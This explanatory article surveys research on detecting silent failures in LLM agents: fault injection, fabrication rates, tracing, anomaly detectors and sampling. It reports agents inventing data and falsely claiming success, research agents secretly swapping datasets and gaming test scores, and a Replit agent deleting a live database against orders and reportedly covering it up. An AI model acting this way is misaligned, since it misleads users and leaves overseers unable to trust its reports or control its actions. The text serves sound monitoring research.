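# Detecting unanticipated failures in LLM agents: monitoring, anomaly detection and horizon scanning

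## What makes a failure unanticipated

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions step by step and carries them out through software tools. Organisations now use these agents in customer service, personnel administration and data analysis. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents handle more variety than automation that follows a fixed plan, but are often less reliable and harder to interpret.

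Designers test an agent for the failures they can think of. Other failures turn up only in use, and many of these raise no error. The agent finishes and gives a well-written but wrong answer. To catch such failures, engineers record and review what agents do, compare new runs with normal ones, check answers against source data, and look for likely problems before release. One simple task can introduce most of the terms these methods share.

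### One task, from request to answer

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for the total revenue in a file of sales. The model first writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a program with given inputs, in this case a program that reads the file. The software around the model runs the program and returns the tool result, which is the rows of the file. The model then calls a calculator to add up the revenue column and writes its final answer. One such execution, from request to final answer, is a *run*. The *trace* of a run records the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results, the timings and any errors. Names differ between teams. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls an attempt at a test task a "trial" and its record a "transcript", with "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms.

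Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, report a case of this sort in which the read returned only half of the rows. The agent added up those rows and gave the total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The read had finished without an error, so the trace held no error message, and a person receiving the answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The researchers had caused the truncation themselves using *fault injection*, a technique in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a test environment to see how an agent responds.

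### Faults, failures and silent failures

A *fault* is something that goes wrong in a tool, data source or component and may lead the agent to fail. The half-read file is a fault. The failure is the wrong total. (It is also a *fabrication*, a specific result stated as fact that the agent's data do not support.)

Faults do not always lead to failures. Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault in each of 2,100 runs, and the agents still reached the right result in 45.6% of them. An agent can also fail while every tool works, for example by stopping too early. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs of agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They found an action that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of the runs. In the rest, the agent had stopped too early.

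A *silent failure* is a wrong outcome that produces no error signal and looks like success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to her card, though the database has no record of it. If the agent had admitted that it could not process the refund, the task would still have failed, but the customer would have known to try something else. Among 1,730 failed customer-service runs, Advani classed 616 as false claims of success, 753 as honest failures, and the rest as ambiguous. Naagarajan and Streif instead count as silent any run that misses its goal without an error or crash, even if the agent openly hands the customer to a human, so their figures and Advani's measure slightly different things.

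Faults can also be silent. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected both explicit errors and silent faults into multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure somewhat overstates how well agents detect silent faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with responses that are well formed and internally consistent, so the fault can be found only by comparing the response with something else.

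### Unanticipated by whom, and until when

A failure is *unanticipated* if the designers had written no test, rule or alert for that kind of failure before it occurred. This includes failures that someone had imagined, because a general expectation such as "the answer may be wrong" is no help in detecting failures until someone turns it into a check.

The same failure can therefore be anticipated by one team and unanticipated by another. Kaynar and colleagues anticipated truncated reads, since they injected them, but a company whose tests cover only missing files and refused permissions has not anticipated them. Once the company records its first truncated file and writes a rule that compares row counts, the next truncated file is an anticipated failure, whether or not the rule works. Receiving a file that is complete but a month out of date would still be an unanticipated failure.

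*Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2023), a paper on medical device safety, uses a finer classification. It sorts errors by whether the makers tested the system for them and whether anyone in the field had met them before. Its example of an error new on both counts is a cartridge problem in the Medtronic 670G, a pump that doses insulin automatically. The problem held back insulin and left no sign in the pump's logs. A user who saw only high blood sugar would sensibly take an extra dose. The delayed insulin could then arrive on top of that dose and push blood sugar dangerously low. The paper calls this error an unknown unknown "before it actually occurred", so the label applies only until the error first occurs.

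The choice of method depends partly on whether the field already knows about a failure. If other teams have already met it, a diligent search can find it before release. If nobody has, a search has much less information to work from, and the designers depend on catching the first cases in operation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that engineers should then return to the system's specification and update both the conditions the system is meant to handle and the safety documents based on them.

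### Odd runs and failed runs

An *anomaly* is a run or step that differs measurably from a reference set of normal runs. It need not be a failure, and a failure need not be an anomaly. The sales task can end in any of four ways:

| | Looks normal | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | The agent reads the whole file, adds up the column and reports $48,750. | The first read times out. The agent retries, finds a backup copy and reports $48,750. |
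| **Failed** | The read returns half of the rows. The agent adds them up and reports $32,000. | The agent requests a missing file again and again until it runs out of steps, and reports no total. |

Endless loops are the standard example of a visible failure. Loops and redundant actions are among the main targets of *TrajAD* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in traces, because safety filters that check one step at a time miss them.

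Healthy anomalies are common because agents vary a good deal even when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Sometimes the unusual run is the better one. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" as written, although it had found a better solution for the user. Some definitions of an anomaly also cover a lot of ordinary work. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) labelled a trace anomalous if it contained repeated calls to the same agent or tool. That rule would flag a run in which an agent correctly adds up the numbers in two files, because it calls the file-reading tool twice.

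Failed runs that look normal are hard to detect. They trigger no error alert because no error occurs, an anomaly detector finds nothing unusual, and the user gets a plausible number. Most of the anomalies that Pathak and colleagues' two best detectors missed were short runs that drifted from the right path without loops or errors, with measurements inside the normal range. Having a second language model review the trace may not help either. Advani found that such reviewers took a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

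Still, whether a run looks normal depends on what the engineers measure. The run that ended in $32,000 is ordinary in length, duration and choice of tools. It would stand out if the trace also recorded how many rows the file contained and how many the read returned.

### "Unknown unknowns"

Research on autonomous systems uses the term "unknown unknowns" for something close to this hard case, but in conflicting senses. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) names dataset shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it later meets, as a common cause of unknown unknowns. *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, by Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, goes further and defines them as data points outside the distribution of known data. By that definition, an unknown unknown looks unusual, at least when compared against a good model of the known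 data.

*Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, ICLR 2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It defines unknown unknowns as situations that arise in deployment, were absent from development and testing, and stem from changes in the system's underlying dynamics *without* a shift in the distribution of the data. For example, in an insulin pump, which the same two researchers had studied earlier, each glucose reading and each dose may lie in its usual range even though a given dose no longer has its usual effect at the usual time. A detector that looks for unusual values will miss this change. In the earlier work, the researchers instead re-estimated the coefficients of a physical model of insulin and glucose from fresh data, and raised an alarm when these moved away from the values for a healthy pump.

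Banerjee and Gupta study time series from several sensors at once, and their definition applies only partly to LLM agents. The truncated sales file resembles the blocked cartridge in that every value in the trace is ordinary, but what the agent received no longer matches the file. However, known equations approximate how a body responds to a pump, while no such equations exist for what an agent should do with a spreadsheet. The definition is also narrower than "unanticipated", which includes even an obvious loop if nobody had written a check for it.

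### What each method needs to know beforehand

*Monitoring* happens during and after a run. Software records the trace. Rules, people or a reviewer model (a language model that reads the trace and judges whether something went wrong) examine it. Designers have to decide in advance what to record and, for automatic alerts, describe the failure. For instance, Kaynar and colleagues' monitor uses a list of known patterns, such as repeating an identical failing call.

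*Anomaly detection* acts at the same time but relies instead on a reference set of normal runs and a way to measure distance from them. Builders fit a *one-class detector* on normal runs only, so they need no examples of failure, but they do need some way to confirm that the reference runs were good. Detection can come early enough to prevent harm. For example, *TrajAD* halts the agent as soon as it flags a step, before the next one begins.

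*Horizon scanning* is a systematic search for early signs of threats or changes that are not yet established. Teams do it before deployment and again whenever the agent's surroundings change. It relies on outside information and needs no traces. For example, a team could foresee truncated reads from a data supplier's notice that long files will soon arrive in pages. The result is a list of failure modes, which Reid and colleagues define as the specific mechanisms through which a system can fail. They treat the likelihood and severity of each failure mode separately, as risk. A failure mode on the list becomes an anticipated failure once someone writes a test or an alert for it.

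### How to score a detector

In an example with ten runs, three failed. A detector scores how suspicious each run is, and the engineers flag the four runs with the highest scores.

| Rank by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | failed | healthy | failed | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy | failed | healthy | healthy |
| Flagged | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

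*Recall* is the share of failed runs that the detector flags, here 2 of 3, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that failed, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs that the detector flags, here 2 of 7, or 29%. All three change if the engineers move the threshold. Flagging the top eight runs would raise recall to 100% and the false-alarm rate to 71%.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank failed runs above healthy ones, without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The three failed and seven healthy runs here form 21 such pairs. The failed run at rank 1 scores higher than all seven healthy runs,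 the one at rank 3 higher than six, and the one at rank 8 higher than two, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Published figures depend on what the detector was supposed to find. Pathak and colleagues report a recall of 96% for a one-class detector on one of their datasets. This means the detector caught 96% of the runs they had labelled anomalous, many of them for loops or errors, not 96% of wrong answers.

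The other concerns how rare failures are. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold so that the detector flags 10% of good runs. Suppose a detector with that setting catches 70% of failures, and that 20 runs in 1,000 fail. It then flags 14 failed runs and 98 healthy ones, a precision of 12.5%, so a reviewer opens an average of eight traces to find one failure. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to rank runs for review, not to replace the review. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.787 over all failures, but only 0.624 in the hard case, where no tool had returned an error. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure was 0.523 to 0.720, and its lower end is barely better than chance.

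## How agents come to report invented data

Naagarajan and Streif's detector did worst on failed runs where no tool had returned an error. To study how such failures happen, researchers need runs where they know both what went wrong and the right answer. Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a test environment, RetryRealistic, that provides such runs. They break a tool on purpose, let the agent continue, and compare its final answer with the known one.

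### The RetryRealistic experiment

An agent in RetryRealistic has eight tools for reading, writing and finding files, querying a database, sending requests to a web server, running a limited set of shell commands and doing arithmetic. The files and databases are real, though small, and the server runs on the same machine. The researchers wrote 30 tasks. The shortest solution to each takes two to seven tool calls, and every task has a second route to the answer in case the obvious one fails.

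For each run, the researchers choose one call and inject a fault the first time the agent makes it. They use nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half of the time if the agent retries. Permission denials, login demands, missing files, failed scripts, malformed output and truncated results never clear up, so the agent has to find the data elsewhere or report that it could not get them.

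The agents were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each accounted for 525 of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared every final answer with the known correct answer. It graded an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. The researchers had also tried asking model judges to sort runs by behaviour, such as retry loops or drift from the goal, but two judges agreed on only 67% of a sample. The same two judges agreed on 94% when they used the simpler grades.

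| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

A team that chose between agents by success rate alone would learn little about how they fail. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku recovered from faults almost equally often, but Haiku fabricated data more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4. About half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with roughly a third for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

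The researchers planned a fault in every run, but tools in the field work most of the time, so these are not rates for agents in ordinary use. The grade also covers any wrong value stated as fact, including plain miscalculations. Because the results tables include only runs with a planned fault, a reader cannot subtract the errors the same agents would have made without one. The figures also do not cover the strongest models. Kaynar and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used elsewhere in the study, as stronger than any of the four agents.

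### Which faults lead to fabrication

The kind of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
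| Failed script | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

For every agent, truncated results led to more fabrication than any other fault. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. The pooled rate of 38.3% probably underestimates how often agents fabricate when data is incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs where truncation was applied, it changed nothing, for instance when the result had only one row to begin with.

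Permission denials had the opposite effect, producing honest failures 78.1% of the time. This is partly because the researchers had barred agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's correct recovery on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the choice of model. In their data, fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and model choice explains 3.8%, so neither is much help in predicting whether a particular run will end in a fabrication. The ratio of 1.6 between them could also change with a different selection of faults or models.

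### Silent ingestion

The researchers call their explanation *silent ingestion*. A tool returns damaged data without an error. The agent treats the data as complete and does not repeat the call, check the size of the result or mention a problem. It then does the rest of the task, often correctly, and states the outcome as fact. The agent that added up half of a sales file followed these steps, and its only mistake was treating the file read as complete.

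As evidence, the researchers counted how often agents repeated the damaged call. The two faults that return bad data, truncation and malformed output, took effect in 609 runs. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of these runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended with the agent reporting invented data.

This count is weaker support than it looks, because the same group would also include any agent that recognised the damage and went straight to another source without repeating a call. The 55 runs with more repeats are too few to show whether repeating helps. For these two faults, a repeated call returns the same bad data, so repeating could help only by leading the agent to look elsewhere.

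A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives better evidence. They took 27 tasks, kept the tool and the point of failure the same, and varied only what the broken call returned. They ran each version with all four agents, three times per task.

| What the call returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
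| A message that the data are unavailable | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Empty results led to little more fabrication than outright denials, even though they, like partial data, carry no error message. Most of the fabrication therefore seems to come from the plausible content of partial data rather than from the missing error. Honest failures stayed nearly constant across the three versions, and replacing partial data with a denial mostly turned fabrications into correct answers. This suggests that after a denial the agents went on to use the second route.

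The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% and 33% of runs, respectively, so it invented answers almost as often when it had no data to misread.

### Do agents invent under pressure?

A rival account holds that fabrication comes at the end of a struggle. The agent retries a failing call, error messages pile up in its context, the step limit approaches, and it makes up an answer. If so, fabrication should become more common as retries increase. Kaynar and colleagues found the reverse among runs with faults that never clear up:

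| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

The table exaggerates the contrast because it counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a truncated read does not visibly fail. Runs with truncated data therefore fall into the top row whatever the agent did, and their high fabrication rate raises the rate for that row. A fairer test compares runs within one group of faults. In runs with permission denials and login demands, agents retried at least twice 22% of the time, and the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often they retried. This is still evidence against the pressure account, which predicts that the rate rises with retries, but it does not show that retrying makes an agent more honest.

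Some agents do invent data after repeated failures, though. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read by hand 900 traces from three models working on ten kinds of office task. In one trace, Llama 4 Maverick had to report the number of customers in a file and their average age. After its programs repeatedly failed to produce an output file, it wrote that it would proceed with a hypothetical example, chose 100 customers and an average age of 35.5, and saved these numbers as the final answer.

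In another trace, Granite 4 Small, a smaller IBM model, failed to get a calculation to run. It successfully printed a greeting to check that the Python tool worked, then saved 191.34 as the total value of a region's orders. That number is the sum of two figures the model had typed into one of its failed programs.

Such cases were rare in Roig's sample. Maverick made up customer data in one of 30 runs of that task. These cases may still explain some of the fabrications that silent ingestion cannot, such as the 16.0% of runs in which agents had been told plainly that the data were unavailable.

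### Written reasoning and instructions to be honest

Agents usually write out some reasoning, called *chain of thought*, before each action. Kaynar and colleagues reran the full set of faults without it, so that the models produced only actions. Correct recovery barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so honest failures, in which the agent admits it did not succeed, fell by about eight percentage points.

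The researchers' explanation is that reasoning gives an agent a chance to write that a result looks incomplete before building on it. The largest increases they report fit this explanation. Fabrication rose from 38% to 52% on truncated data and from 16% to 28% on malformed output. But it also rose for every other fault, including those with explicit errors, so catching incomplete data can be only part of what the reasoning does.

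They also tried a short instruction that told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Overall fabrication fell to 13.7%, while correct answers fell by less than one percentage point. The improvement came mostly from faults with an explicit error. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% on permission denials, for instance, but did not improve on truncated data, where it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats half a file as the whole file can follow the instruction and still report the wrong total, because every number it used came from a tool.

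### Filling a gap with something similar

Agents also report unsupported results when every tool works. One of Roig's tasks asks six questions about orders in a company database. The test software generates the questions at random. Some are about a company with no records, so the right answer is 0. DeepSeek V3.1, the best of Roig's three models, got everything right in only 14 of 30 runs.

In some failed runs, the agent found no match for the company, picked another with a similar name and used that company's figures. In others, it dropped the company from the query and counted everyone's orders. The agent often mentioned the substitution in its working text, but the task called for a file of answers, and a person who opened only that file would see an ordinary number.

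Roig suspects that developers have trained models so strongly to be helpful that they avoid giving no answer. He did not test this directly, but adding a hint to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if the company was missing reduced the problem. Success rose from 52.9% to 87.5% over eight batches of 30 runs. The hint had two parts, so the gain can't all be attributed to the rule about missing companies. Most of the remaining failures involved missing values for an order's *status*, which the hint did not mention. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, the company behind the benchmark, and he studied only three models, each without its extended reasoning mode.

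Agents can produce a wrong zero just as easily. Granite 4 Small guessed that a region's code was "SW" without looking up the codes the database used. The query matched nothing and returned zero, which the agent reported. Zero is sometimes the right answer in these tasks, so an engineer could not simply flag every zero.

Agents can create silent faults in their own code. Llama 4 Maverick often guessed a column name and wrote code that suppressed the resulting error, so the program ran normally and gave an average customer age of 0.0. In most such runs, the agent read its output, recognised that the age was impossible, and corrected the program. A wrong but plausible average, such as 41, would not have given it that reason to recheck the program.

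In several runs of a task with four spreadsheet files, Granite 4 Small tried to open the files with its database tools. When that failed, it created new tables, filled them with a few made-up rows and ran real queries on them to answer the questions.

### Claiming success without checking

Sometimes an agent falsely reports that it has completed the task, as with the airline refund that Advani describes. Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, measured how far such claims can be trusted in technical work. They asked agents to install a program that searches software for defects and run it on an open-source project, using 35 combinations of program and project. The researchers had built a working setup by hand for each combination, so they knew what a real analysis should produce.

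The table gives the share of tasks that two of the agents claimed to have completed, and the share that a researcher confirmed by re-running the setup and inspecting the output.

| Underlying model | Mini-SWE-Agent: claimed | Mini-SWE-Agent: verified | ExecutionAgent: claimed | ExecutionAgent: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 63% | 54% |
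| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87% | 63% | 86% | 77% |

Mini-SWE-Agent, a general-purpose coding agent, claimed success on every task with three of the four models, but with the weakest model only about 9% of its claims were correct. ExecutionAgent's claims were much closer to its verified results, and with two models it claimed less than it had achieved. Bouzenia and colleagues averaged the claimed rates over three runs but verified only one run. Gaps of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but the gap between 100% and 9% is far too large to explain this way.

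The false claims usually followed a step that had worked. Some agents asked the analysis program for its version number, got a reply, and stopped. Others ran the program on a toy example but never on the project. In other cases the project compiled but was not analyzed. After any of these steps, an agent could correctly report that "the tool runs", but not that "the analysis is complete".

Agents also treated successful runs as failures. Mini-SWE-Agent, running on Gemini-3-Flash, analysed the program curl and correctly reported three warnings. It then took an outdated status message to mean that its working environment had failed, and never recognised that the analysis had succeeded.

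### Research agents that replace the data

Agents that run whole research projects have more room to depart from their instructions, since they choose the experiments, write the code and write the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To ensure that no model had been trained on the data, they invented a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

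The researchers then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with the flipped labels, so it should score about 80% or 70% at most. They expected a higher score to mean that a system had looked at the test answers during training.

Neither system had done so. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. In those four runs, it had used a small sample of the data or generated its own dataset, although its instructions included a script that loaded the real data. The finished papers did not always mention this.

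Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one run, it used a subset of the data and scored 71%, above the 70% ceiling. In the other, it generated an artificial dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. That run scored 66%, so a check for scores above the ceiling would have missed it. Luo and colleagues found the replacement because they examined more than the finished paper.

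No tool had failed in these runs and the real data were available, so neither silent ingestion nor a long struggle with errors readily explains the replaced datasets. The researchers instead suspect the systems' internal scoring, which seems to favour quick solutions with good results. They did not isolate scoring as the cause of the replacements, but they showed in another setting that it rewards good test results.

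In this test, each system received five candidate experiments and had to choose which to pursue or report. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results. Once that candidate had the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. In ordinary use, a system that selects by test score can mislead even when it reports a real result, because it has picked the luckiest of several.

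### The Replit incident

One case outside the laboratory involved both a false report and serious damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding service Replit. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted his live database despite his order to freeze all code changes. Lemkin said that it then tried to cover up the deletion with fabricated reports and user data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) also reports his complaint.

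The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually anyway. Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options. For him the practical risk was the same either way, because a user who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The claims about fabricated data rest on Lemkin's account and the screenshots he posted. In one screenshot, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why it acted as it did, because a model can also make up explanations of its earlier actions.

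Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect the user's data, but they would not help a user check whether the agent's next report is true.

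## How monitoring systems record and review agent runs

When the Replit agent told Lemkin that he could not restore his database, he had no other source of information. A monitoring system provides one, because the software around the agent records each model call and tool call as it happens, including those the agent leaves out of its final report.

### Recording the run

Monitoring starts with *instrumentation*, code that developers add to the agent's software to record each operation. Several monitoring products support the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common standards for data about running software. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. Spans can contain other spans. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the run with the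 half-read sales file could produce six of them, with the last five inside the first:

| Span | What happened | What the record shows by default |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The whole run | Agent name, duration, no error |
| `chat` | The model asks to read the file | Model, amount of text in and out |
| `execute_tool` | The tool returns half of the rows | Duration, no error |
| `chat` | The model asks for a sum | Model, amount of text in and out |
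| `execute_tool` | The calculator adds up the column | Duration, no error |
| `chat` | The model answers 32,000 | Model, amount of text in and out |

The standard requires an error attribute only if the operation ended in an error, and the file read ended without one. The default record also omits the rows and the final answer, because the software records message content only if the team switches this on. Anyone who opened that record would see a short and apparently successful run.

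Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, advises that when one agent passes work to another, the first should record the hand-over and the second should record its own model and tool calls under its own name. Anyone reading the records can then tell which agent did what.

OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as in development. Attribute names may change, and an alert that depends on an old name could stop working without notice.

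### From record to alarm

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) built *LumiMAS*, a three-layer system that logs agent runs, detects unusual ones and explains them. They designed it for applications in which several agents work together, such as a trip planner with three agents.

The first layer logs when the application and each agent start and finish, every model call and tool use, and any errors.

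The second layer turns the log into numbers. It computes 35 measurements for each agent, including running time, pauses between steps, failed tool calls, repeated actions and the length of the final output. A separate language model converts each text the agents write into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. LumiMAS feeds the measurements and the texts to two *autoencoders*, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. A third autoencoder combines the compressed versions. The researchers train all three only on healthy runs, so they rebuild unusual runs poorly, and a large rebuilding error raises an alarm.

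In the third layer, a language model reads the log of the flagged run and gives it one of six labels, including "benign". Another model looks for the agent that introduced the problem and explains how it spread. The person who takes over receives the log along with the label, the suspected source and the explanation.

Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 healthy runs of each application and tested the detector on 200 further runs, half of which contained a failure. The combined detector gave these results:

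| What went wrong | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agents gave unsupported answers | 65% | 12% |
| The agents gave biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| A user's request contained malicious instructions (three attacks) | 84% | 24% |
| A web page contained malicious instructions | 94% | 6% |
| Someone had planted false information in the agents' database | 61% | 65% |

The web-page attack showed up in the measurements because it sent agents from one deceptive link to the next, which used up time and tool calls. The planted information did not have this effect. In the planted-information test, the combined detector flagged healthy runs slightly more often than failed ones. The detector that used only the agents' texts did better, with a recall of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. The half-read sales file is also a case of wrong data in an otherwise ordinary run, and none of the 35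 measurements counts the rows that a tool returned.

The average recall was 76.8% and the average false-alarm rate was 26.7%, with each of the three attacks through user requests counted separately. If 20 of 1,000 runs failed, a detector with these rates would raise about 15 true alarms and 262 false ones.

The labelling step can reduce false alarms because the model can mark a flagged run as benign. Solomon and colleagues report that this cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average, which would leave about 105 false alarms in the same example. The model can also mark a real failure as benign, so a team should measure recall again after this step.

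The autoencoders learned only from healthy runs, but the researchers used both healthy and failed runs to set the alarm threshold. A team that wants to detect unanticipated failures has no examples of them, so it may choose a worse threshold.

The detector can also become less reliable when the application changes. When the researchers gave the trip planner a new tool for checking the weather, the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording an agent's description raised the rate only to 27%. Retraining takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but the team first needs a new set of healthy runs from the changed application.

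### Before an action, during a run or afterwards

Only a check that runs before an action can stop it. In the Replit case, the check would have had to run before the agent deleted the database. Such checks delay every step they cover, and they cannot use evidence from what the agent does next. The delay varies by method, from an average of 8.4 seconds per decision for the fastest reviewer model that Solomon and colleagues tested to 0.057 seconds for LumiMAS's own detector.

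LumiMAS, which Solomon and colleagues describe as working in real time, uses some measurements that are available only after an agent has finished, such as its total running time and the length of its final output. The detector can therefore quickly assess an agent's finished work, but it is not designed to approve each tool call in advance.

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that works during the run. Once an error appears in the trace, a reviewer model reads the trace after every step and can send the agent up to five corrections per run. The monitor called the reviewer model an average of 6.4 times per run, while the agents took 11 steps. Waiting for an error saves money when nothing is wrong, but a truncated file produces no error, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with a planned truncation.

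Reviewing a run after it ends doesn't delay the user, and the reviewer can read the whole trace. This may be early enough if the agent reported a wrong sales total, since the team can still send the shop owner a correction, but if the agent deleted a database, the review can only speed up the repair.

### Single steps or whole traces

Some failures can't be detected by reviewing any single step. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one conversation, the customer asks for the total price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. The agent's last reply may be polite and fluent but still wrong, so a reviewer has to look back three turns to check that it confirmed the right order.

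Human reviewers read the conversations in full and listed 30 recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues then rated how well the agent's built-in reviewer model catches each one. They rated detection "medium" for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, both visible in a single reply, and almost nonexistent for problems that can be seen only by reading the whole conversation. These are the researchers' own ratings, not measured rates, and they cover a single agent.

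Reviewing whole traces takes more compute because the reviewer model has to read more text for each verdict. The review also has to wait until the trace is complete, unless the monitor rereads the growing trace after each step, as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor does after an error.

### Every run or a sample

Teams can save money by reviewing only some runs, and this works well for common failures. If 2% of runs fail in the same way, a random sample of 1,000 runs will contain about 20 examples.

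Reviewing a small random sample of runs will probably miss a rare failure. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs, five of them fail in the same new way, and the team reviews a random 1%. Each failed run has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the failures they see, the chance of finding at least one falls from 4.9% to 3.5%.

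To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five failed runs, the team would have to review about 45% of all runs. If it kept the 1% sample, it would need about six million runs to reach the same 95% chance, and by then the agent would have failed in this way about 300 times.

The timing of sampling also matters. OpenTelemetry recommends recording attributes that can be important for sampling as soon as a span begins. These are the type of operation, the model requested, its provider, and the server's address and port. None of them shows how the run will end, so sampling at the start cannot favour failed runs.

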